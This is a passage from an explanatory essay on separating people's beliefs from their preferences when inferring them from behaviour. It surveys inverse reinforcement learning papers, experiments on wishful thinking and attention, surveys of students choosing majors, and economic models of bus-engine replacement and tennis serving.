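They also tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. When the program adjusted their commands to produce the movements they seemed to expect, the players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is indirect evidence about their beliefs, because nobody knows what the players expected, and a slower spacecraft would also help someone who understood the game but reacted slowly.

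### One planner for many rewards

Rohin Shah's neural network, which matched its agents' behaviour but learned useless reward functions, was part of a larger project described in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. The agents moved through grids with several good and bad places, where each move could slip sideways. The researchers gave them different biases. Some discounted hyperbolically, and others could see only nearby rewards. An overconfident agent expected its moves to succeed more often than they did and walked close to dangerous squares, while an underconfident one took long detours around them.

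The aim was to learn such biases from data, because choosing one by hand is risky. For example, a student wrongly expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

The main assumption is that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments, even when its rewards differ. This is a form of independence of mechanisms: changing the reward function does not change the planner, and knowing the rewards in one task does not help to infer the planner. Reddy and colleagues make the same assumption about beliefs, but here it covers the whole planner. This assumption is strong for people, who may have different habits and rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

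Suppose an agent visits the same map twice with different rewards and takes different routes. A planner that ignores rewards cannot explain both routes, so this excludes one trivial explanation. But if every map is different, a planner could ignore rewards and list a route for each map, and only a preference for simple planners would count against it. The greedy pair also remains possible if rewards can depend on actions, because the same greedy planner fits every task when each reward function rewards the observed moves. The mirror image remains possible too, because its planner can pursue the opposite of its rewards in every task.

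The researchers therefore needed a further assumption and tried two. In one version, they trained the planner on tasks where they knew the agent's reward function. If the agent is known to want a distant green square and walks towards it, a planner that avoids rewards predicts the wrong moves. A greedy planner also predicts the wrong moves if the reward comes only on arrival, because the first step earns nothing. In the other version, they knew none of the rewards but kept the learned planner close to an optimal one, which also rules out the reward-avoiding and greedy planners.

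Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy worsened the reward estimates more than learning the biases improved them, even when some rewards were known. The experiments therefore don't show how well a shared planner would work if the network could plan exactly.

### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

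Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward function and the agent's beliefs about its environment together. To separate the two, they assume the agent's beliefs are fairly accurate, and a number λ sets how much weight this assumption gets.

The test used an agent that crosses a 5 by 5 grid from the bottom left corner to the top right, with 100 recorded journeys of 50 steps each. The method expresses the reward function as the probability that each square is the goal, so the correct answer gives the top right corner a probability of 1.

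| Method | Probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|
| Beliefs first, then rewards | 0.36 |
| Both together, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Both together, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Both together, λ = 10 | 0.41 |

With λ at 0.001, the method inferred that the agent believed it could move diagonally, which the grid does not allow. Most of these diagonal moves led towards the goal, so the inferred beliefs contained information about the reward function, as they did with the single training task for the mixed-up buttons. An independence test over many goals could provide evidence against the inferred belief in diagonal moves without assuming that the agent's beliefs are accurate, but Wei and colleagues did not try one.

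The assumption that the agent has accurate beliefs works here because the simulated agent does have them. The same assumption would give the wrong answer for Ana on grey mornings, and Wei and colleagues leave biased agents to future work. They also tested their two methods on simulated robots that run and hop, and at least one of the two beat all the earlier methods in six of nine settings. But the scores in these tests measure how well the robots moved, not whether the inferred reward function was correct.

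*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies people who do not notice part of their surroundings. The paper calls a simplified picture of a task a *construal*. In its example, a customer prefers a bakery in a closed courtyard to a fast-food restaurant outside. The only way into the courtyard is through an unlocked building. If the customer doesn't realise the building is unlocked, they go to the restaurant, and an observer may conclude that they prefer fast food.

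In the simulated version, each maze contains a pink goal, a yellow goal and solid blocks with pale notches that a walker can pass through. Four walkers cover every combination of two preferences and two construals, so preferences and construals vary independently. Each walker crosses three mazes. The hardest case is a walker who prefers pink but does not notice the notches, so it can reach the pink goal in only one maze.

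A program that inferred only the reward function assigned high probability to this walker preferring yellow. A program that inferred the reward function and the construal together correctly identified pink as the preference. The second program could do this because the walker went to pink in the maze where pink was accessible without notches. Its inference about beliefs was also easy, since the only question was whether the walker noticed the notches.

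Rane and colleagues gave the same task to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70 per cent inferred the preference correctly, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other cases. The researchers told participants in the instructions that each walker always chooses their preferred goal if they think they can reach it, so participants did not have to work out how the walkers turned preferences into choices. The participants' answers had a correlation of 0.97 with the second program's answers and 0.76 with the first's, but each correlation is based on only four cases.

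### An agent that does not yet know its tastes

Agents can also have false beliefs about what they will enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. Its results are proofs rather than simulations. An observer who assumes only that the viewer learns to choose well can infer at most the viewer's favourite genre, but with a more specific assumption the observer can infer how the genres compare.

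Suppose the probability of choosing a genre grows exponentially with how much the viewer currently expects to enjoy it, and those expectations gradually become correct. The observer can then work out how much more the viewer enjoys one genre than another by taking the logarithm of the ratio of how often each is chosen. If the viewer chooses thrillers 50 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and horror 20 per cent, they enjoy thrillers more than comedies by ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51, and more than horror by ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. These figures assume that the observer knows how random the viewer's choices are, and that one unit of enjoyment multiplies the odds by e.

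Early mistakes remain in the count but matter less as the viewer makes more choices. If the viewer's total error after t choices grows no faster than √t, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t. It would be about a tenth as large after 10,000 choices as after 100. The guarantee is weaker when the viewer rarely chooses some options.

Here the observer separates preferences from beliefs by assuming that preferences stay the same while false beliefs disappear. The method would fail for someone who sees one bad thriller and never tries another. Their false belief would last, and the observer would mistake it for a dislike of thrillers.

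### Small errors in the assumed planner

No assumed planner exactly matches a real person. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the standard assumptions tolerate. The answer depends on whether the inferred reward function must rank all policies correctly or only identify the best ones.

| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
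|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even without an error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong level of randomness |
| Causal entropy maximising | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

None of the three tolerates an error about how the agent discounts the future or what its actions lead to. Skalse and Abate thought a small error of either kind would probably still give similar policies. Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. It proves that even an arbitrarily small error of either kind can lead to a distance of about 0.5.

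Suppose, for example, that an analyst assumes Ana puts the chance of rain under a black sky at 0.5. The analyst can add 1,000 points to her reward for leaving her umbrella at home when it rains and subtract 1,000 when it stays dry. These changes cancel out at a probability of 0.5, so the new reward function fits her behaviour just as well. But if she really puts the chance at 0.51, the changes add 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20 points to the expected reward for leaving the umbrella at home, which outweighs everything else she cares about that morning. A smaller error has the same effect if the changes are larger.

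Discounting allows a similar trick. Suppose an analyst thinks an agent values a reward one step away at 90 per cent of an immediate one. The analyst can add 900 points for entering a café, −100 for each further step spent there and −1,000 for leaving, and the discounted total is zero however long the agent stays. If the agent's rate is actually 91 per cent, entering the café and staying for good gives a total of about −111 points, so the agent would avoid a café that it likes.

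Independence could help here, although Skalse and Abate do not consider it. The added rewards cancel only if they match the belief the analyst assumes. If that belief were 0.3719, for example, the added rewards could be +6,281 and −3,719. Someone could work out the belief to four digits from this reward function, so the two share information. An independence condition would count against such a reward function, at least if the probabilities take many digits to write. The café rewards similarly contain the assumed discount rate. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, and independence would be one such restriction.

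The same paper proves that small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preferences. Suppose someone chooses an apple over a pear 50.5 per cent of the time. Under the rule used for the films, the apple is worth 0.02 more. If a small sample instead gives 49.5 per cent, the analyst infers that the pear is worth 0.02 more. This mistake is minor if the person hardly cares which fruit they get, but it could be serious if they care a lot and choose almost at random, because even a strong preference would then move their choices only slightly away from 50 per cent.

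These theorems concern what an analyst can guarantee, not what usually happens. An analyst who preferred small, simple reward functions would probably not add 1,000 points for getting wet. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Chan and colleagues found large errors when the assumed planner was wrong and smaller errors when it was closer to the truth.

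The use of the reward function matters too. Rane and colleagues cite a bound on how much worse a machine performs if it ignores the person's false beliefs when it learns from them:

γ × R<sub>max</sub> × D / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward or penalty for a single step, and D is the largest difference between the true and believed probabilities, summed over all the results of an action. If γ is 0.9, R<sub>max</sub> is 1 and D is 0.1, the loss is at most 9, out of a possible total reward of 10. The bound shrinks to zero as D does. It does not contradict the theorems, because it applies to a machine that does the same task in the same environment, whereas the distances compare how two reward functions rank every policy.

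### Beliefs that depend on the reward

Some artificial agents break the independence of beliefs and preferences by design. An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment usually learns to predict everything it observes, but its designers can train the model to be accurate only about what affects the agent's rewards. Wei and colleagues call this decision-aware model learning and cite a 2020 paper by Grimm and colleagues on *value equivalence*. A value-equivalent model gives the same values as the real environment for the relevant plans, even if it is wrong about everything else.

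For example, a warehouse robot might handle 1,000 kinds of item but have a reward that depends on only ten of them. A value-equivalent model could track those ten and ignore the rest, so the model would show which items matter to the robot. There are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> ways to choose ten items from 1,000, so the model and the reward function share about 78 bits if the choice follows no simple pattern. Requiring I(P:U) ≈ 0 would rule out the robot's true beliefs and preferences, and would favour a false account in which the robot tracks every item but cares about only ten.

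The model's probabilities may also be false. Suppose a robot loses 10 points if it rains, and the probability of rain is 0.2. Its expected loss is 2, the same as under a model that predicts a loss of 2 every time. If the robot's plans depend only on expected losses, it never has a reason to correct such a model. An observer who assumed, as Wei and colleagues do, that the robot's beliefs were accurate would then be wrong about them.

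People may do something similar. Rane and colleagues base their mazes on *value-guided construal*, the theory that people leave out details that do not help them plan. A walker who wants the yellow goal has little reason to notice the notches around the pink one. That walker's construal would depend on their preferences, whereas the construals of the four simulated walkers do not.

The warehouse robot's model depends on its reward function even if we condition on a description of its surroundings, because the reward function determines which parts of the surroundings the model includes. An experimenter could detect this dependence by giving the robot a new reward function and letting it learn again. The robot would start to track different items, whereas an agent that tracked everything would keep the same model.

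## Experiments on whether people's beliefs and preferences vary independently

Researchers can change what people know or what they stand to gain, but they can't reprogram people's preferences as they could a robot's. Some researchers give people new information and measure how their plans change, assuming that their preferences stay the same. Others give people a reason to want a particular outcome and check whether their beliefs shift towards it.

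### Telling students what graduates earn

Students who plan to study engineering tend to expect good pay from it, but they may also enjoy it more than other subjects. Asking them once about their plans and expectations can't show how much pay and enjoyment each matter, so Wiswall and Zafar (2011) changed students' expectations in *Determinants of College Major Choice*. They asked 488 undergraduates at New York University how likely they were to graduate in each of four groups of subjects or to drop out, and what they would expect to earn at age 30 in each case. They then showed the students what people with each kind of degree actually earn and repeated the questions a few minutes later.

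Many students' guesses were far off, and on average they overestimated the earnings of women with degrees in economics or business by 31 per cent. Students tended to raise their own expected earnings from a subject if they had guessed too low for it, and to lower them if they had guessed too high. These revisions were modest, at just under 1 per cent for an error of 10 per cent.

Wiswall and Zafar treat a student's log odds of choosing a subject over humanities as a sum:

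log odds = taste for the subject + effect of expected earnings, ability and so on

"Taste" covers every other reason for preferring the subject to humanities. If the figures did not change taste, subtracting the first log odds from the second removes it and leaves the effect of the new expectations. The first answers are not enough on their own because, as Wiswall and Zafar point out, taste could explain all of them even if earnings and ability had no effect. That explanation resembles the greedy pair, whose reward function rewards whatever the agent does.

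Comparing different students gave an elasticity of 1.6, meaning that a student who expected a subject to pay twice as much, relative to humanities, had about three times the odds of choosing it. Comparing each student's answers before and after receiving the information gave an elasticity of 0.15, so doubling expected relative pay would raise the odds by only about 11 per cent. This second estimate is clearly lower than the first and not clearly different from zero. Wiswall and Zafar conclude that students who expect a subject to pay well also tend to like it more, and that analysts who ignore this greatly exaggerate the importance of pay.

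Careless answers can't easily explain the gap between 1.6 and 0.15. Random error would have to make up about nine-tenths of the variation in the revisions, but a control group that answered twice without new information gave nearly the same answers both times. Commitment to a subject explains some of the gap. First- and second-year students, who can switch more easily, responded about twice as strongly as the whole sample, but still much less than the comparison between students would predict.

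The method assumes that information about earnings doesn't change students' tastes. Wiswall and Zafar can't test this directly, and they describe two ways it could fail. A student who learns that a job pays well may suspect that it is unpleasant in some way the survey didn't ask about, which would make pay seem less important to students than it is. Or reading about earnings may make students care more about money, which would make pay seem more important than it is. The short interval between the two sets of answers helps to rule out other changes in taste, as do the survey's many questions about working hours, marriage and ability.

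Even if the assumption holds, "taste" still includes beliefs, such as how much a student expects to enjoy the coursework. That expectation may be quite wrong if the student has never attended an engineering lecture. The experiment therefore separates the expectations that Wiswall and Zafar measured from everything else, including other expectations. The results also depend on how the model assumes students make decisions. In a fuller model of lifetime earnings, assuming that students do not mind risk made their plans appear several times more sensitive to pay.

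### Hoping for a high price

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) varied what people wanted while keeping their information the same. 145 Oxford students saw the same charts of past wheat prices and predicted the price on a later day, which was always between £4,000 and £16,000. About half played farmers, who in most sessions earned £1 more for every £1,000 increase in that price, and the others played bakers, who earned £1 less. Nobody could influence the price, and an accurate prediction earned a bonus.

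The farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than the bakers' (standard error £123), excluding 13 students who admitted shading their predictions. Including them reduces the gap to £390. The gap is less than 4 per cent of the price range, but it could still noticeably change the probabilities students assign. Suppose a student with nothing at stake thinks the price is equally likely to end up above or below £10,000, with a standard deviation of £2,000. If hope raises a farmer's estimate by £226 and lowers a baker's by the same amount, the farmer will put the chance of a price above £10,000 at about 54.5 per cent and the baker at about 45.5 per cent.

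The gap was £292 among students who thought that market prices are unpredictable and £613 among those who thought they are predictable, although a difference of this size could be due to chance. If the gap arose because students who thought the task was hopeless named a price they liked, it should have been largest in the first group.

Mayraz also used the experiment to compare two theories of wishful thinking. In one, people choose how optimistic to be by weighing the pleasure of a hopeful belief against the cost of being wrong. The version Mayraz tested implies that a bonus five times as large should reduce the gap to a fifth. The gap was in fact £298 with a £1 bonus and £645 with a £5 bonus, an increase that may be due to chance. In Mayraz's own model, hope distorts beliefs whatever the cost:

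q(s) ∝ p(s) e<sup>ψf(s)</sup>

Here p(s) is the probability the person would give to state s with nothing at stake, f(s) is their payoff in that state, and ψ measures optimism. The resulting belief q contains information about the payoffs unless ψ is zero, so I(P:U) ≈ 0 would fail for anyone who is substantially optimistic or pessimistic.

### Shocks, losses and failed replications

Later experiments have not consistently found the effect. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, report that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez failed to replicate Mayraz's result in 2022 and instead found apparent pessimism. Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Krizan and Windschitl found that people tend to predict the outcomes they want but do not state higher probabilities for them. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent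 is wishful thinking?*, attributed both optimism and pessimism to people misreading their own arousal, but de Molière and Harris (2016) could not replicate earlier findings that higher stakes change judgements of likelihood.

Most laboratory studies had offered people gains, so Engelmann and colleagues tested whether threats have a stronger effect. Participants identified patterns on a screen, for example by judging whether a striped patch leaned left or right. They knew that one of the two patterns could bring an electric shock or a loss of money, and that their answer would not change whether it did. The experimenters varied which pattern carried the threat and paid a bonus for correct answers. In each of the first four experiments, people were less accurate when the threatening pattern appeared.

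| Threat | Participants | Task | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild electric shock | 60 | Direction of one striped patch | 4.1 points |
| Losing £0.10 or £5 | 221 | Direction of one striped patch | 16.5 points |
| Losing £1 | 426 | Overall direction of eight patches | 4.3 points |
| Losing £1 | 407 | Majority colour among 100 dots | 8.5 points |

Average accuracy across all these participants was 78.1 per cent for harmless patterns and 69.8 per cent for threatening ones. Differences between people in this tendency were fairly stable, with a correlation of around 0.5 between participants' scores in one half of the trials and their scores in the other half.

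A fifth experiment divided 600 people into two groups with the same sums of money at stake. The first group started with £16 and lost 50p whenever the bad pattern appeared. The second started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the good pattern appeared. The first group was about 14 points less accurate when the news was bad than when it was good, while the second was about 5 points more accurate. People in the second group may have been hedging, since reporting "no gain" gave them a chance of the bonus if they gained nothing else. The reversal was small and not statistically significant among people who described themselves as risk-loving, which fits this explanation.

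These results suggest that what people want often affects what they believe, but that the size of the stakes matters little. Raising the loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious, but the drop in accuracy grew by only 2.7 points, which could be chance. If beliefs reflect only whether an outcome is bad, not how bad, they share about one bit of information with the outcome's utility. Mayraz's formula implies a closer connection, in which the distortion grows in proportion to the stakes. When Mayraz halved the stakes in two sessions, the gap was £260 instead of £495. This matches the formula, but the estimates were too imprecise to exclude a constant gap.

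Wishful thinking may be consistent with Bayes' rule. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024) propose that people treat their feelings as evidence, so when something feels better or worse than they expected, they update their beliefs as they would after an observation. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, checked the five experiments behind this proposal. The results of the first three held when Borghi and Shankar added back participants who had failed attention checks. They could not find the data for the fourth and could only partly reproduce the fifth. If the proposal is right, people's beliefs can depend on what they want even when they update those beliefs rationally.

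### Learning more where more is at stake

Preferences can influence beliefs without any bias. *Rational inattention*, a theory associated with the economist Christopher Sims, assumes that learning takes effort and that people learn more when mistakes would be worse for them. This can tie beliefs closely to preferences, as a small worked example shows.

Suppose two states are equally likely, and a person gains M for correctly guessing which one holds. Learning costs λ per unit of information. If the person learns enough to be right with probability q, the expected gain minus the cost is

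qM − λ[ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)]

The expression in brackets is the amount of information, which rises from 0 for a blind guess to ln 2 for certainty. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the best choice:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = M / λ

If M equals λ, the person learns enough to be right 73 per cent of the time. Doubling M raises this to 88 per cent, and doubling it again to 98. The person's confidence is justified in each case. But the log odds of the belief equal M/λ, the stakes divided by the cost of learning, so someone who knew the cost could work out the stakes from the belief.

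People respond much less sharply to incentives than the formula predicts. In Engelmann and colleagues' dot task, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether there were more red or blue dots, for a possible bonus of either 5p or £10. The larger bonus made people spend about 17 per cent longer and raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. According to the formula, someone who was right 75 per cent of the time for 5p would be practically certain to be right for £10. Participants may have tried hard for reasons other than money, or found counting dots too tedious for either bonus. The 9 per cent who said they always counted took 14.4 seconds on average and were right 88 per cent of the time, while the 53 per cent who said they never counted took 3.1 seconds and were right 73 per cent of the time.

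In the other tasks with the striped patches, a larger bonus made people concentrate more without making them more accurate. Stakes can therefore affect beliefs through attention only when there is something more to learn. A person choosing a career or a medical treatment usually has much more to learn, so stakes could affect beliefs more in those choices than in a task that lasts a few seconds.

People can also focus on evidence that favours their own side. Mayraz describes an experiment on bargaining before a trial, in which people playing the plaintiff predicted a larger award from the judge than those playing the defendant, even though both were paid for accurate predictions. Each group may have better remembered the arguments it had studied for its own case. A person's beliefs would then depend on which side they were on, even if hope had no direct effect on those beliefs.

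### Liking what is within reach

Beliefs can also influence preferences. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Philosophers and economists use the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that adjust to what seems possible.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost tested whether people's preferences change with their beliefs about what is likely in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). Before the 2000 US presidential election, they gave 288 people different impressions of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. People who cared about the result found a candidate more desirable when he seemed more likely to win, even if they supported his opponent. A second study, with 203 students, found a similar pattern in attitudes to possible changes in tuition fees.

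The ratings might reflect new beliefs instead of new preferences. Someone who hears that a candidate will probably win also learns that many voters approve of him, and may take this as evidence that he would govern well. Separating the two would require changing the chance of an outcome without giving people information about its quality, for example by using a public lottery.

Adaptation is another possible explanation for some of Wiswall and Zafar's results. Third-year students disliked engineering and natural sciences, relative to humanities, more than younger students did. Wiswall and Zafar attribute this partly to the cost of changing subject late in a degree, but some students may have come to dislike subjects that were no longer open to them. Adaptation could also help explain why students like the subjects they expect to pay well. If tastes adapted within minutes, this would violate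 the assumption that information doesn't change them, and the response to pay would be even weaker than the figure of 0.15 implies.

### Reading a stranger's walk to lunch

People routinely infer what others want and believe from what they do, and often agree about it. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, using animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spaces, so at least one is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck, but a building hides the other space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

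Most observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find that truck behind the building. They infer both a desire for something that never appears in the animation and a belief that turned out to be false. Baker and colleagues compared such judgements with the output of a program that calculates how a rational walker would move under each combination of desires and beliefs, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the desires and beliefs from the path. Averaged over similar scenarios, the program's output correlated at 0.97 with people's judgements about desires and 0.91 with their judgements about beliefs. A simpler version, which assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, matched people's judgements less well.

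These correlations measure how well the program predicts the observers' judgements, not whether those judgements are correct. The student is a drawing, so he has no real preferences to check them against. His path would also fit someone who likes Korean food best and wanted a short walk first, or someone who heads for the food he likes least. Observers reject these explanations because they assume that people take efficient routes to things they want. The program is built on much the same assumption, so its agreement with the observers is good evidence about how people explain behaviour, but not about whether their explanations are true.

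For the same reason, agreement between observers adds little evidence that they are right. If a hundred observers all assumed, as the analyst did earlier, that Ana knew the real chance of rain, they would agree about her preferences and all be wrong. Rane and colleagues gave their participants a shared assumption in the instructions. People with different assumptions may disagree, as the Americans and Indians did when they explained the same behaviour differently.

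A shared assumption may still be a good one. People act on these inferences every day, and their friends usually correct them when they make a mistake, such as buying the wrong lunch. A direct test would privately give real people particular goals and beliefs, film them, and ask strangers to infer both. If the strangers succeeded, we would know that their assumption suits people in that setting. They would still have needed the assumption, because the path alone can't separate the goals from the beliefs.

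### Which dependences an observer could detect

Clara's exchange rates, introduced earlier, show which of these dependences would mislead an observer without the observer noticing. The rates are again calculated from the expected-utility formula. When her beliefs and utilities were independent, her rates were 1 and 4 in boots, and 3 and 12 in suede.

Now suppose Clara is prone to wishful thinking. When she wears suede, she badly wants it to stay dry, and this lowers the odds she gives to rain by a third. That is a change by a factor of 1.5, which is close to the ratio between the farmer's and the baker's odds in the example with a standard deviation of £2,000.

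| | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Boots | 1 | 4 |
| Suede shoes | 2 | 8 |

The forecast still multiplies the rate by 4 in both rows, so the table passes the earlier check for independence. The observer would conclude that suede shoes double the relative value of a taxi, when they triple it. The check misses any wishful thinking that follows Mayraz's formula, because the wishful thinking multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on the shoes and not on the forecast.

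Engelmann and colleagues' first experiment gives some reason to think that real wishful thinking is less regular. The threat of a shock reduced accuracy by about 8 percentage points on the hardest patterns, where people were right roughly 60 per cent of the time, and by 2.4 points on the easiest, where they were right roughly 80 per cent of the time. The threat therefore reduced the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.4 for the hardest patterns and 1.2 for the easiest. If beliefs behave like these answers, hope has less effect when information is clear, and a large enough sample might reveal this difference.

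The check can also miss adaptive preferences, just as it can miss the effect of the earlier forecast that also changed the value of a taxi. If a forecast of rain persuaded Clara that a wet walk is rather pleasant, the observer would underestimate how much the forecast changed her odds of rain. Wiswall and Zafar could not have run the check or detected this kind of change among their students, because they varied information but not tastes.

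Attention is easier to detect. If Clara glances at the forecast when she wears boots but studies it when she wears suede, the forecast might multiply her odds by 4 in the first case and by 8 in the second. The last cell would then be 24 instead of 12, so the observer would know that something was wrong, but not how to divide the 24 between her beliefs and her utilities.

The association between students' tastes and their expected earnings is the most damaging of the dependences measured here. It rules out recovering preferences by assuming that beliefs and tastes are uncorrelated, though it does not affect methods that follow each person through a change in information. Assuming no correlation made pay look roughly six to eleven times as important as it did when each student served as their own comparison (the lower figure leaves out students' largest revisions). Even after allowing for students'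 views of their own ability, estimates from the first answers alone were still several times too large for most subjects.

One student's answers would reveal little of this association. If tastes and expected earnings were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, they would share about 0.2 bits of information per subject, or less than 1 bit over four subjects. An independence test on one person could not detect so little, but the same correlation across hundreds of people would seriously distort an estimate of what they want.

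## Field data on real choices

Economists who study careers, purchases and games face the same two unknowns as Ana's observer, and they can rarely control either. They see a worker turn down a promotion or a reader give up on a serial, and they have to estimate what the person wanted. They usually use a *dynamic discrete choice* model, in which people pick from a short list of actions ("discrete") and each choice affects the situations they face later ("dynamic").

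### Replacing bus engines

In a classic application from 1987, John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines of the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. A new engine is expensive, but an old one costs more to run and may break down. The model gives each action a value:

reward now + β × expected value of next month's situation + shock

The discount factor β measures how much next month counts compared with this one. The expected value depends on Zurcher's beliefs about how quickly the bus will add mileage. The shock is whatever he knows that month that the economist doesn't, such as an odd noise from the engine. Zurcher chooses the action with the higher total.

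The shocks make his choices look partly random to the economist. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the log odds of choosing one action over another equal the difference between their values before the shocks. If he replaces 20 per cent of engines at a certain mileage, the log odds of replacement are ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, so replacing an engine at that mileage is worth about 1.39 less to him than keeping it, in units set by the spread of the shocks.

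Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this model predicts exactly the same behaviour as a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent enjoys some randomness in its own choices. So we couldn't tell from any record of Zurcher's choices whether he heard odd noises or liked variety.

### Known beliefs, unknown rewards

*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that in this model an economist cannot recover a person's rewards from choices alone, even if the economist knows the person's beliefs, the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. Choices reveal only differences between actions, so the economist has to assume the reward for one action in every situation. With this assumption, called a *normalisation*, the economist can work out the other rewards.

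Economists often set the reward for quitting to zero. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang that does this for readers of serial fiction, who decide after each chapter whether to continue. This can misstate readers' rewards, though it seems reasonable because someone who stops gets nothing more from the story. Suppose a reader continues 88 per cent of the time after a cliffhanger, so the log odds of continuing are about 2. If the reward for quitting is set to zero and we ignore later chapters, the estimated reward for reading the next chapter is also about 2. But the reader might instead get nothing from the chapter and lose about 2 by quitting without learning what happens.

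Both accounts predict that a fee costing the reader 1 would reduce the figure to 73 per cent. If the publisher instead offered a plot summary to anyone who quits, the first account predicts no change, while the second predicts that the reader would carry on only half the time. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions, like the one about the fee, are safe even when the rewards are not identifiable. An economist who only wants to set prices may therefore not need to know the true rewards.

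### Unknown beliefs as well

The gap widens if the economist doesn't know Zurcher's beliefs either. Suppose there are ten bands of mileage and two actions. The records give ten numbers, the probability of replacement in each band. The reward function has 20 unknowns, one for each band and action. Zurcher's beliefs about which band a bus will be in next month add another 180, nine for each band and action. The discount factor brings the total to 201.

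Rawat and Rust give a trivial reward function that fits any such records, in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. For the engines above, replacing would be worth ln 0.2, or −1.61, and keeping ln 0.8, or −0.22. The difference is −1.39, as it should be. This solution works with any beliefs. Before the shocks are known, the value of being in a situation is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated action values, which here is ln(0.2 + 0.8) = 0. Every future situation is therefore worth the same, so Zurcher's expectations make no difference.

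This is a noisy version of the greedy pair, and it would pass an independence test for the same reason. Economists exclude it by making specific assumptions about beliefs or rewards.

### Assuming that people know the odds

The most common assumption is rational expectations, which means that Zurcher's beliefs match the true frequencies. The economist can then estimate his beliefs by counting how often buses move from one band to the next. Rawat and Rust point out that newer methods, which learn from recorded transitions without estimating their probabilities, still make this assumption implicitly.

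Professional tennis shows how the assumption affects an estimate. A server has two attempts to land the ball in the right part of the court, and loses the point if both miss. A riskier serve is harder to return but more likely to miss. *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition* (Dupuy, 2026) analysed the serves of 151 male professionals, using point-by-point records from the volunteer-run Match Charting Project. On average, 61 per cent of first serves and 91 per cent of second serves landed in.

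Dupuy assumes that players are perfect maximisers, so a player who serves more safely than is best for winning must want something besides winning. Dupuy proposes that such players enjoy winning rallies. Under this interpretation, 119 of the 151 players prefer to win points through rallies, 76 of them by a statistically significant margin, and the average player values a point won that way about a third more than one won by the serve alone. Without this preference, players would win 0.4 percentage points more of their service points. That would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by about $33,000.

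The preference is plausible, but a mistaken belief could produce the same serves. Dupuy cites players who say they want to enjoy themselves on court, but also observes that saving energy would push them towards shorter points. Suppose a safe second serve lands 94 per cent of the time and wins 60 per cent of the points when it does, so it wins 56.4 per cent overall. A riskier serve lands 88 per cent of the time and wins 65 per cent of those points, so it wins 57.2 per cent overall. A player who chooses the safe serve may enjoy the extra rallies, or may wrongly believe that the risky serve lands only 85 per cent of the time and so wins only 55.3 per cent overall.

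### Assuming that people want to win

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, also used the Match Charting Project but made the opposite assumption. They took the reward as known, since a professional presumably wants to win, and estimated the beliefs. They studied the server's choice between serving to the receiver's left, right or body.

If a tennis player cares only about winning and sends half his serves in each direction, he must think the two directions are about equally good, or he would favour the better one. If he wins 70 per cent of points in one direction and 60 per cent in the other, his belief is wrong. Anderson and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole service games, in which the server needs at least four points and a lead of two. They describe each player's beliefs with 32 numbers, because there are too few records to estimate a separate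 belief for every score and direction.

For all ten pairings of elite players in their main analysis, they calculated a serving strategy that should have done better than the server's own. Rafael Nadal won 71 per cent of his service games against Novak Djokovic, and would have won 91.5 per cent with the calculated strategy if Djokovic had not adapted to it. They conclude that the players choose nearly optimally given their beliefs, and that they fall short mainly because they have false beliefs about their own strengths and their opponents'.

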